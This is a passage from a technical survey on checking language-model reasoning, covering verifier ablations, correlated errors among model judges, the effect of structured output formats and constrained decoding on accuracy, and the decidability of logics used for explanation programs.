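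A second ablation tested the use of separate model calls for translation. VeryTrace normally extracts the context from the question alone in one call, then translates the reasoning in another. This is meant to stop the translator from leaving out a constraint because the reasoning violates it. Combining the two calls lowered the AIME score from 90.0% to 86.7%, a difference of one problem, and the score on small planning grids from 94.7% to 88.4%. It raised the kinship score from 69.3% to 70.7%, a difference of two questions out of 150. Only the planning difference is sizeable, but 88.4% is not a possible score on the 150 trials reported, so the two versions may have been tested on different samples.

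The separation is also incomplete. The second call adds any assumptions stated in the reasoning to the context, and the audit checks each ASSUME step against that context. A false assumption could therefore enter the context and then pass the audit because it is consistent with that context.

### Giving the inferences to a reasoner instead

In VeryTrace, a model judges whether each verbal inference is valid. In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), the model decides only which facts hold, and a deterministic program called a reasoner draws the conclusion.

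An expert first writes an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, together with the rules that decide the question. For example, US evidence law defines hearsay as a statement made out of court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. In simplified notation, the rule is:

```
Statement(s) and OutOfCourtStatement(s) and hasAssertion(s, a)
  and introducedForLegalIssue(s, l) and provesTruthOfAssertion(s, l)
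  → Hearsay(s)
```

The model reads a case, identifies the statement, the assertion and the legal issue, and marks each condition as true or false with a justification. Suppose a witness testifies that Susan told her that Tom was in town, and a lawyer offers this to prove that Tom was in town. All five conditions hold, so the reasoner classifies the statement as hearsay. If Arthur told Bill in English that he thought Mary robbed the bank, and a lawyer offers this only to prove that Arthur knew English, the last condition fails. A reviewer who disagrees with a verdict can find the condition the model got wrong.

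Sadowski and Chudziak tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on three tasks with 94 cases each. Besides hearsay, the models judged whether a scientific text describes a method being applied to a task, and whether a claim about eligibility follows from a clinical trial's criteria. The table shows average percentages. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that were right, recall is the share of positive cases that the system found, and F1 combines the two.

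| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 85.3 | 69.0 | 75.2 |
| Chain of thought | 85.7 | 68.2 | 74.1 |
| Model marks conditions and gives the verdict | 77.7 | 71.2 | 70.1 |
| Model marks conditions, reasoner gives the verdict | 79.4 | 84.7 | 79.8 |

The full system found many more positive cases but also produced more false positives. Its lead over prompting with examples was statistically significant overall, but the test treats 33 combinations of model and task as independent even though all eleven models answered the same questions. When the tasks were tested separately, only the one about scientific methods showed a significant gain. On hearsay, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting scored slightly higher than the full system, with an F1 of 76.4 compared with 75.9.

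The reasoner scores almost ten points higher in the last two rows, but the gap may come from the harm done by a second model judgement rather than from any benefit of formal logic. The gap was largest on clinical trials, at about 20 points, yet the rule for that task simply classifies a claim as following from the criteria if the model has already marked it that way. The reasoner therefore mostly copies the model's judgement there, whereas the alternative asks the model to decide again.

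Structured decomposition also needs rules that determine a single answer. Because the same symptoms can fit several diseases, it scored an F1 of 0.145 in a test on diagnosing respiratory infections, while prompting with examples scored 0.979. It has no repair loop, so if the model marks a condition wrongly, the reasoner applies the rule to the wrong fact. VeryTrace doesn't need an expert to write rules for each subject, and it can prompt for a correction.

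### Does a second model catch the first one's mistakes?

A model's judgement is not a proof, and an auditing model may make the same mistake as the model it audits. *SymStep* (2026) raises this problem for systems in which the same model makes and verifies a claim, as in VeryTrace's fairest test.

Using a different model as the checker helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. When one model's answers were used to grade another's, shared mistakes counted as correct.

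Adding more auditors has limited value for the same reason. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By the standard formula, n judges with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For these ten, that is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5.

Supporters of the mixed approach reply that models judge small questions much better than long arguments. When Ling and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether whole solutions to GSM8K problems were correct, it approved nearly all of them, recognising 98% of the valid solutions but only 4% of the flawed ones. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, had models judge each step using only the premises it depends on, and the models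 identified errors more accurately by 6 to 16 percentage points. VeryTrace uses questions of this kind, and its results with audits alone support the supporters' claim on planning and kinship, but not on AIME.

A small question can still mislead two models in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied judges that applied specific written criteria and found that their errors were correlated across vendors and across two kinds of judge. Narrow questions may reduce errors without making the remaining ones independent. For factual premises, a system can use evidence from outside the model. The system described in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) checks factual claims against retrieved sources and uses a solver for the logic, but it still asks a model which premises each step depends on.

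Zhong and colleagues tested their verifier on GSM8K solutions from *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of worked solutions in which people marked the first mistake. The verifier accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. The arithmetic in GSM8K suits the machine checks, so the error rates could be higher for verbal reasoning.

### When repair helps

Telling a model where its reasoning went wrong can greatly help it correct the mistake. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) found that models of the time were bad at finding logical mistakes but good at correcting them once told the location. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still struggled to find errors even with a correct solution to compare against. An external checker can supply the location. *LogicTrack* goes back to the first step that fails, so later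 steps don't build on it. *SymDiag* (2026) labels each failed step and indicates whether the model should patch it or rewrite the reasoning around it.

It is unclear how reliably VeryTrace finds the faulty step. ProcessBench was designed to test this, but Zhong and colleagues report only whether the verifier accepted or rejected each solution. A mismatch in a COMPUTE step is easy to locate, but the auditor may wrongly reject a DEDUCE step.

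False alarms matter more as the original model improves. Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 problems correctly. At the error rates measured on GSM8K, the verifier would reject about 103 of the correct solutions and 90 of the flawed ones, so more than half of the solutions sent back for repair would already be correct. Long programs are also more likely to be wrongly rejected, because every check must pass. If each audit independently rejected 1% of valid steps, a flawless program with 30 audited steps would fail 26% of the time.

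If the fifth check fails, VeryTrace has the model revise its reasoning once more and returns the resulting answer unchecked, rather than abstaining. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many of the returned answers had passed verification, or how accurate the ones that passed were, so we can't tell how much more a user should trust an answer that passed than one that didn't.

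## Does writing in a fixed format make models reason worse?

CRANE and VeryTrace let a model reason in ordinary language before anything has to fit a grammar, whereas Perrier asks for typed steps from the start. If a fixed format makes models reason worse, his approach loses right answers before the checker runs. If it doesn't, one of the main reasons for leaving the reasoning free no longer applies.

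Some researchers have found that writing in a fixed format makes models reason worse, and others have found that it doesn't. Most of the disagreement comes from what else they changed along with the format and how they scored malformed answers.

### Early results and the dispute over prompts

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, Last Letter (in which the model joins the last letters of four names) and a puzzle about people swapping objects.

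The study compared ordinary text with three ways of getting structured output. In the loosest, the model answered freely and then converted its answer into a structured format. In the next, the prompt described a format such as JSON. In the strictest, the model ran in JSON mode, a setting meant to produce valid JSON.

Models usually did worse on the reasoning tasks when the format was enforced more strictly. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% in ordinary text and 23.4% when the prompt gave a JSON schema. It scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON without a schema. On classification, JSON mode often matched or beat ordinary text, perhaps because it limited the model to the possible answers.

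Some of these losses had little to do with reasoning inside a format. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer field before the reason field every time, so it answered before writing any reasoning. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON outputs on GSM8K didn't parse, so malformed text may explain much of its low score.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the prompts differed between conditions. He works for .txt, a company that specialises in structured generation, so he has an interest in the result, but the prompt he used as his main example is hard to defend. This recorded JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter told the model that it must use "the tool", but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or describe any fields.

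Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Structured output scored 78% on GSM8K and unstructured output scored 77%. On Last Letter the scores were 77% and 73%, and on the swapping puzzle they were 44% and 41%. These differences are small. Last Letter has 150 test questions, so the four-point gap is six questions. His grammar for that task also required an answer of exactly four capital letters, which rules out some wrong answers that an ordinary JSON grammar would allow.

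The way an experiment extracts answers can affect measured accuracy more than the format does. Kurt rescored one set of free-text answers from Tam and colleagues. With a strict search pattern, 35% were marked correct, compared with 57% using the original study's language model and 61% using a more flexible set of patterns.

Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a newer interface that enforces a full schema. With the schema enforced, the model scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in ordinary text. It was about one point worse on the swapping puzzle and three points better on Last Letter. All three differences are smaller than the variation between prompts in ordinary text.

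### Three possible causes

Suppose a model answers the pencil question correctly in ordinary language but gives 43 when asked for JSON. The instruction could have caused the error, because a request for JSON may lead the model to write a shorter or different explanation even if no software enforces the format. The mask could also have caused it, by blocking a token the model needed or pushing the model towards an unlikely continuation. Or the format may have had only an answer field, leaving no room to multiply 3 by 12 before answering.

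A better prompt or more training might fix the first cause, a better sampling method the second, and an extra field the third. An experiment that compares ordinary text with masked JSON can't separate the effects of the first two, because it changes both the instruction and the mask at once.

### Separating the prompt from the mask

*The Format Tax* separates them. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on MATH-500, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). They compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Each format had a reasoning field followed by an answer field, so the models had room to reason. The prompt showed the grammar, some examples or both, and they ran each prompt with and without a mask.

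The table shows each model's accuracy in free text and the average change when it used a format. None of these runs allowed hidden reasoning before the visible output.

| Model | Free text (%) | Format requested, no mask | Format requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
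| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models have open weights. Their accuracy was significantly lower than in free text in 72 of the 144 combinations of model, task, format and mask setting, and significantly higher in 4. Chance would produce about seven significant results at the threshold used. The losses were most consistent on MATH-500, where accuracy was significantly lower in 40 of 48 combinations. On GPQA, which has only 198 questions, few differences were significant.

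To separate the causes, they compared runs with and without the mask, using the same prompt, which contained both the grammar and examples. For the open-weight models, the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. They conclude that better masking methods could recover only a small part of the loss.

The average understates the effect of the mask in some settings. When we average the six open-weight models' results for JSON on MATH-500, the loss is 6.6 points without the mask and 11.0 with it. The mask helped in other cases. Nemotron 3 Nano lost 24.7 points on MATH-500 when asked for LaTeX, but only 4.2 when a mask enforced it.

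The newer closed models show that the loss is avoidable. On average, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did at least as well when asked for a format as they did in free text. But GPT-5.4-nano often failed when a mask enforced a format other than JSON. Its score on MATH-500 fell by 59 points with masked XML, because it would write a placeholder in the answer field, such as an instruction to proceed by algebra, instead of solving the problem. It scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON and that the skill didn't carry over to other formats.

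#### Shorter reasoning

A reasoning field lets a model reason at length, but the model may not do so. In the open-weight tests, 71% of structured outputs were shorter than the free answer to the same question, and the median change was 162 fewer tokens. Right answers became wrong most often where the length changed most, in either direction. Some of these changes are random, because each answer was a single sample, but the pattern held for all six models. The format instruction may therefore reduce accuracy partly by shortening the reasoning.

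A format can also improve how a model reasons. On ZebraLogic, Nemotron 3 Nano often began its free-form answers by filling in a table before working through the clues, and early mistakes then led to more. The JSON reasoning field led it to work through the clues in order, and its score rose by about eight points.

Separating reasoning from formatting recovered most of the lost accuracy. Accuracy was 6.8 points higher on average when the model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second call than when it produced a single structured output. Two calls were significantly better in 42 of 72 comparisons and worse in 2. Allowing hidden reasoning first raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average, with 43 comparisons significantly better and 11 worse. Two calls sometimes beat even the original free answers, for example by 8 points for OLMo 3.1 32B on GPQA. Reformatting alone can't explain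 that, so the second call may also have corrected answers or made them easier to extract.

#### Counting malformed answers

Lee and colleagues counted correct answers even when the output around them was malformed. This suits their question about reasoning, but it leaves out the main benefit of masking, which raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If malformed outputs were correct about as often as valid ones, the share of outputs that were both correct and valid would have risen from about 32% to 51%. For an explanation language, this share matters more than accuracy alone, because a checker can use only valid programs.

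### Why a mask can't make the right answer less likely

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, score outputs more strictly and add a mask without changing the prompt or required format. They divide constraints into three kinds. A format constraint fixes the structure around the answer but allows any answer. A validity constraint also uses known facts about the answer, for example that it must be a whole number. A reasoning constraint restricts the reasoning itself.

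They prove that, under certain conditions, a mask can't lower the probability of the right answer. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning that the model has already written, and Y* the right answer, made up of tokens s₁ to s_T. At step t, masking divides the probability of each allowed token by Z_t, the total probability that the model gives to all allowed tokens. With P for the model's own probabilities and P_C for the masked ones, multiplying over all the tokens in Y* gives

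```
P_C(Y* | x, R)  =  P(Y* | x, R) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)  ≥  P(Y* | x, R)
```

Each Z_t is greater than 0 and at most 1, so dividing by their product can't lower the probability. If the mask blocks any token with positive probability along the way, the right answer becomes strictly more likely.

The proof's two main premises are that the reasoning R is the same with and without the mask and that the grammar allows Y*. It also treats one exact string as the right answer. If there are several right answers, as there usually are for explanation programs, the mask makes each one that the grammar allows at least as likely as before and makes the rest impossible.

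A small test by Nguyen and colleagues illustrates the second premise. They told four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked those two words and allowed only alternatives such as "Good" or "Bad". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The models could still classify most of the reviews correctly, but the restriction conflicted with the instruction.

### Where the proof stops

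A higher probability for the right answer doesn't guarantee a better final choice, because wrong answers can gain even more. In the earlier example of how masking distorts probabilities, valid string A rose from 0.06 to 0.60, while valid string B rose from 0.36 to 0.40. If B is right, a single masked sample is right 40% of the time, up from 36%, as the proof requires.

But the mask has reversed the order of A and B. Out of 100 samples without a mask, we would expect about 36 of B, 6 of A and 58 that are invalid, so voting over the valid ones picks B. Out of 100 masked samples, we would expect about 60 of A, so voting picks the wrong answer. Choosing the most probable complete string goes wrong in the same way.

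Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, so it starts with A with or without the mask. Without the mask, the model would probably go on to write something invalid, which a parser would catch. With the mask, it writes a valid but wrong answer instead. If greedy decoding would have produced a right answer that the grammar allows, the mask doesn't change it, because each of its tokens is still the most likely one available.

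The proof also doesn't cover a grammar that applies to the reasoning, because such a grammar changes R. Suppose an unconstrained model writes ordinary prose 80% of the time and is right in 90% of those cases. The rest of the time it writes pencil programs, and half of those are right, so its overall accuracy is 82%. If a mask allows only pencil programs and they are no better than before, accuracy falls to 50%, even though the grammar allows the answer 29. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint can help or hurt when it keeps some good reasoning and removes some.

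### Gains from each kind of constraint

Their experiments used ten open-weight models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters to solve the problems, and an eleventh to extract answers in some conditions. The table shows the percentage of right answers on Last Letter for five of the ten. In the JSON columns, the model reasoned inside a JSON field. In the other columns, it reasoned in ordinary text and then gave its answer in JSON.

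| Model | JSON, no mask | Format mask | Format and validity | Free reasoning, no mask | Format mask | Format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

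The format mask helped a lot when the model had been writing invalid JSON, but changed almost nothing when the outputs already parsed. Qwen3.5-9B gained more than 60 points, although Nguyen and colleagues counted JSON inside a Markdown code block as a failure, and many programs would accept it.

The validity constraint required exactly four letters and raised scores by up to 17.4 points. In one case, the model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but wrote "oya", and the constraint led it to write "oyaa" instead. Other gains came from removing spaces or, on GSM8K, from writing 28 instead of 28.00, differences that a more flexible scorer would have ignored. Such rules are easy to write when the designer knows something about the answer, but they catch only some mistakes. For example, a rule that the number of pencils must be a whole number wouldn't block a wrong answer of 43.

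Comparing the two halves of the table shows the effect of moving the reasoning into JSON. With both constraints, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned in JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. Qwen3-8B did slightly better in JSON. Shorter outputs may again be part of the problem for small models, since Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 73 tokens in JSON and 157 when it reasoned first.

The prompt may explain even more. Kurt reported 77% for masked JSON on the same task, apparently with the same Llama model, but his prompt included a worked example and the prompts behind the table did not. The 75-point difference between his result and the table's is far larger than any effect of the mask on its own.

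The reasoning constraint only forced the model to begin with "Let's think step by step." On GSM8K, this changed scores by −0.3 to +2.5 points. On problems from AIME 2026, three models gained 1.1 to 2.4 points and Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.6. Because the rest of the reasoning was unconstrained, these results provide little evidence about the effect of a grammar that controls every step.

### Small models and valid wrong answers

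Formatting may take up more of a very small model's ability. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal device. Each attempted 1,000 synthetic problems involving arithmetic, logic and similar skills. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in another a mask also enforced a schema with only an answer field.

| Share of outputs (%) | Prompt only | Schema enforced |
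|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Right, whether or not valid | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Right and valid | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5 | 88.9 |

The enforced schema lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when all right answers were counted. The drop was about one point, which is within the margin of error, when only answers that software could use were counted. The last row shows the more serious change for a user. With the prompt alone, more than a third of the outputs failed visibly, so the software could retry or abstain, whereas with the schema nearly all the failures looked valid.

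Lack of room to reason probably caused much of the loss. On two-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3% when the schema allowed only an answer. In a smaller study, four models scored 26.8% with a schema that had only an answer field, 36.5% with one that also had a rationale field, and 40.7% when they reasoned first and formatted the answer afterwards. That study used only 20 problems per task type, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

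Enforcing the schema raised the score of at least one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, because it wrote such poor JSON without help. Its score also depended on whether vLLM or SGLang ran the model, so some of the apparent effect of the format may come from the software.

Ray's most striking result, and the hardest to explain, came from having Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid with or without the schema enforced, but accuracy fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48.0% with the schema enforced. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting, such as 180 minutes instead of 30.

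This shouldn't happen if the prompt stays the same and the mask allows every correct string the model would have written. By the inequality above, those strings can't become less likely, so something else must have changed. A JSON validator usually ignores spacing and the order of fields, but a masking engine may allow only one spacing and order, blocking text the validator would accept. The prompts may also have differed, or the engine may have had a fault. Ray doesn't isolate the cause. The result is still a useful warning to test masked systems on whole tasks, but it isn't good evidence that masking itself makes models reason worse.

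### Training a model to suit the grammar

If models reason worse in a fixed format because it is unfamiliar, training should help. *GrammarRL* tests this with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. The method needs no examples with right answers.

For each input, the model writes three outputs under the mask, and a search adds a fourth, high-probability output. A frozen copy of the original model, run without the mask, then scores each output in two ways. The direct score measures how likely the output is given the input, and penalises strings that are valid but unnatural. The reverse score measures how well the copy could reconstruct the input from the output, and penalises outputs that leave out information. Training raises the probability of outputs that score above the average of the other three.

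An illustration in the paper shows the problem this is meant to fix. A model would most likely begin with "great" or "huge", but the grammar forbids both. The mask leaves only unlikely words, so the model picks "real" and ends up with "real disaster" instead of the correct "major success". After training, the model should be likely to begin with "major".

The tests had Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters translate English into written sign-language glosses, classify scientific abstracts and find names in text. Compared with greedy decoding under the same mask, training improved results by 9.8 points on average and helped in all nine combinations of model and task. Both scores were needed. With only the reverse score, the 8B model's result on finding names fell from 75.2 to 59.7. Training wasn't always best, since a search over several masked outputs scored 85.7 on that task without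 training, compared with 78.7 for the trained model.

These results fit the pattern in the closed models, which seem to handle familiar formats. But none of the tasks needed several steps of reasoning, and neither score measures whether an inference is valid. Each new grammar also requires new training, as with other fine-tuning.

### How the findings fit together

The TC0 theorem concerns grammars that leave no room for intermediate steps. Ray's answer-only schema comes closest to this, although the theorem doesn't predict his scores. Lee and colleagues tested only formats with a reasoning field, so the losses they found must have another cause. Nguyen and colleagues prove an inequality that applies only after the reasoning is finished, so it can't rule out earlier losses.

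All of these effects could occur with the pencil problem. A request for JSON might lead the model to write a shorter explanation and add the 7 by mistake. After that explanation, a mask on the answer field couldn't make 29 less likely, but 43 might still have the highest probability. If the format had no explanation field, the model would have to work out the answer without writing any steps.

When only a checked final program is needed, the evidence favours letting the model reason first and applying the mask late. The evidence is much less informative about cases where every step should be in a formal language.

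### The missing tests on reasoning languages

The model can still write ordinary sentences in a JSON reasoning field, where the mask controls the surrounding brackets, quotation marks and field names. The pencil language's grammar, by contrast, controls every token of the reasoning. Models have also seen vast amounts of JSON in training, but they may never have seen a new explanation language. Both differences suggest that any loss in reasoning quality could be larger than in the JSON tests.

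There are also reasons to expect a fixed format to improve reasoning. A language with only a few operations may stop a model from skipping steps, much as the JSON field helped Nemotron 3 Nano with logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which masking made models better at translating text into logic. They also warn against applying their own findings to grammars that encode correctness as well as presentation.

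A grammar meant only to control presentation can accidentally restrict content. For example, one XML grammar for MATH-500 doesn't allow the characters < and > inside the reasoning field, so a model constrained by it can't write x > 0 in the usual way. Designing an explanation language involves many choices like this, and each could rule out a step that some problems need.

The existing work on full reasoning languages doesn't measure how much the format itself harms reasoning. Perrier compared typed programs with answers that had no reasoning. Codex did better with Python programs than with chains of thought, but an interpreter did the calculations for it. One of the modes Ray lists for his benchmark is a typed trace, in which each step has its own structured entry, but his tables give no results for it.

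A better test would give the same model the same questions in at least four conditions: free reasoning, a prompt that asks for the explanation language, the same prompt with a mask, and free reasoning followed by translation into the language. The prompts would need equally good examples, and each condition would need the same total number of tokens. The test should count right answers, valid programs, and valid but wrong programs separately. Some questions should need long programs, since a small loss of accuracy at each step could add up.

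The test should include current large models, because most models in these experiments are small and the closed ones now have successors. It should also run them with hidden reasoning turned on and off. When it is on, a model may solve the whole problem before it writes the first typed step, so the test would measure only what is lost in writing up the solution. Turning it off makes the model reason in the program itself, which is the case that matters most for Perrier's view.

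## How expressive can the language be while checking stays automatic?

The pencil language has no way to write "if", "at least" or "every box". Adding them would let the language express more reasoning, but a check that now takes a moment could then take centuries or never finish.

### Parsing, deciding and checking a certificate

Suppose a shop has five sealed boxes containing 12, 19, 26, 31 and 45 pencils. A model outputs the claim that a customer can buy exactly 83 pencils without opening a box. Checking this claim could mean any of three tasks.

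*Parsing* tests only whether the claim is well-formed. A parser does this almost instantly, but it would also accept the same claim about 84 pencils, even though that claim is false.

*Deciding* means working out whether the claim is true. The obvious method is to try every selection of boxes. There are 32 selections here, but 50 boxes would give more than a quadrillion.

*Checking a certificate* is possible if the model also supplies evidence, in this case the boxes of 12, 26 and 45. The checker confirms that the shop has these boxes, then adds up the numbers. Even with 50 boxes, it would need at most 49 additions.

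Parsing stays easy however much a designer adds to the language, but deciding whether a claim holds quickly gets harder, and at some point no method works for every claim. Certificates remain useful well beyond that point.

### A ladder of languages

Each language in the table can express something that those above it can't.

| Language | What it adds | Pencil example | Deciding whether a claim is true |
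|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line arithmetic | Calculations with known numbers | 3 × 12 − 7 = 29 | One calculation per line |
| Propositional logic | "And", "or", "not" and "if" | If she gave away the red box, she gave away the blue one | Always possible, but known methods can take exponential time |
| Quantifier-free linear integer arithmetic | Unknown whole numbers | x boxes of 12 and y boxes of 7 hold 45 pencils | Always possible, but known methods can take exponential time |
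| Presburger arithmetic | "Every" and "some" for whole numbers | Boxes of 12 and 7 can exactly fill every order of 66 or more | Always possible, but can take at least doubly exponential time |
| First-order logic | "Every" and "some" for any objects and relations | Every box that Ana packed holds a pencil that she borrowed | A search finds a proof if the claim follows, but may never end if it doesn't |
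| General programs | Loops with no set limit | Keep changing the number of pencils until one is left | No method works for every program |

#### Arithmetic and conditions

Checking a program in the pencil language takes little compute, partly because every line states its result. If the lines left out their results, a program could start with 10 and square it 40 times, and the checker would have to handle a number with over a trillion digits. Since the model has to write out those digits, a short program can't require a huge calculation.

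Propositional logic adds conditions. Suppose Ana's three boxes are red, blue and green, and r, b and g stand for the claims that she gave each one away:

```
r or b or g      she gave away at least one box
not r or b       if she gave away red, she gave away blue
not b            she kept the blue box
```

It follows that she gave away the green box. A solver could confirm this by trying all eight combinations of true and false. But with 300 claims, there would be more combinations than atoms in the observable universe.

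Deciding whether any combination makes a formula true is *NP-complete*. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and here the certificate is the combination itself. An NP-complete problem is in NP, and a quick procedure can translate every other NP problem into it. A fast method for all propositional formulas would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, and most researchers believe no such method exists. This result concerns the worst case, but solvers often handle large formulas from practical problems quickly.

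An explanation program usually contains a different kind of claim, that a conclusion follows from its premises. One counterexample refutes it, but confirming it requires ruling out every counterexample, and even the shortest proof may be very long.

#### Unknown numbers

With *quantifier-free linear integer arithmetic*, the program can state constraints on whole numbers that the question doesn't give. If x boxes of 12 pencils and y boxes of 7 hold 45 pencils in total, then 12x + 7y = 45, and the only solution in non-negative whole numbers is x = 2 and y = 3. "Linear" means that a formula may multiply an unknown only by a fixed number. Deciding whether a solution exists is still NP-complete, and a solution serves as the certificate.

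If formulas could multiply two unknowns together, no algorithm could determine for every equation whether it has a whole-number solution, as Yuri Matiyasevich finished proving in 1970. The pencil language can safely include `mul(boxes, each)` because both numbers are known. A designer who adds unknowns to the language also has to restrict multiplication.

*Presburger arithmetic* adds quantifiers, the formal versions of "every" and "some". The claim about large orders becomes:

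```
for every n >= 66, there are x >= 0 and y >= 0
such that 12x + 7y = n
```

Testing orders one by one would never finish. In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger gave a method that replaces each quantifier with an equivalent condition that doesn't use it, until only simple arithmetic remains. This method always finishes, but any method for this language needs at least doubly exponential time on some formulas. A doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ grows from about 4 billion when n is 5 to about 18 quintillion when n is 6.

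#### Any objects and relations

Formulas in *first-order logic* can describe people, boxes or anything else. In an example from *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (Belle, 2023), a propositional rule can state that if Alice smokes and is Bob's friend, then Bob smokes, while a single first-order rule can state this for all pairs of people.

With a fixed list of people, "every" is shorthand for a long series of "ands". For 1,000 people, the smoking rule becomes a million propositional rules, which is still finite. If the list is open, different conclusions can follow. In another of Belle's examples, Bob has a friend, Carol isn't his friend, and nobody is their own friend. If Alice, Bob and Carol are the only people, Alice must be Bob's friend, but if there may be others, his friend could be someone else.

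First-order logic without a fixed finite list of objects is only *semi-decidable*. A program can check all possible proofs in order of length. If the conclusion follows from the premises, the program eventually finds a proof. If it doesn't, the search may continue forever, and the user can't tell whether to keep waiting. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no method can avoid this in every case.

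#### Loops without a limit

General programs can repeat a step until a condition holds. Suppose a program halves the number of pencils if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, until one pencil is left. The Collatz conjecture is that this program stops for every positive starting number, and it is still an open problem.

The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will stop. Turing proved that no program can always do this. Suppose a checker H could. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops if H outputs that D will stop, and stops if H outputs that D will loop. H is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

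*Rice's theorem* extends this to every property of what a program computes, unless all programs have the property or none do. One such property is answering every pencil question correctly. For any program P, we can build a program Q that first runs P and then, if P stops, solves the pencil question correctly. Q answers correctly exactly when P stops, so a checker for correct answers would also solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the program's text, such as whether it parses or passes a type check.

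Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman argued in *Expressiveness and Tractability in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (1987) that the more a language can express, the harder it is to work out what follows from statements in it. One of their examples was a small language for describing concepts, in which a program could quickly determine whether one description was more general than another. Adding a single operator for narrowing a relation, for example from "child" to "daughter", made the problem intractable. A designer therefore can't assume that a small addition to the grammar will make checking only slightly harder.

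### Why proofs remain checkable in an undecidable logic

These limits apply to programs that have to find the answer themselves. If the model supplies a proof, the checker has much less to do. Suppose a first-order proof shows that box 7 is full:

```
1  For every x, if Ana packed x, then x is full    premise
2  Ana packed box 7                                premise
3  If Ana packed box 7, then box 7 is full         from 1, x = box 7
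4  Box 7 is full                                   from 2 and 3
```

To check line 3, the checker replaces x with "box 7" in line 1 and compares the result with what the model wrote. For line 4, it confirms that line 3 has the form "if A, then B", that line 2 is A and that line 4 is B. It never has to try any other box or choose a rule. The proof is finite and each comparison ends, so the check always ends, even though the logic is undecidable.

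A short certificate can also settle a claim about infinitely many cases. The following seven lines show that boxes of 12 and 7 can exactly fill every order of at least 66 pencils:

```
66 = 2×12 + 6×7        70 = 0×12 + 10×7
67 = 5×12 + 1×7        71 = 3×12 + 5×7
68 = 1×12 + 8×7        72 = 6×12 + 0×7
69 = 4×12 + 3×7
```

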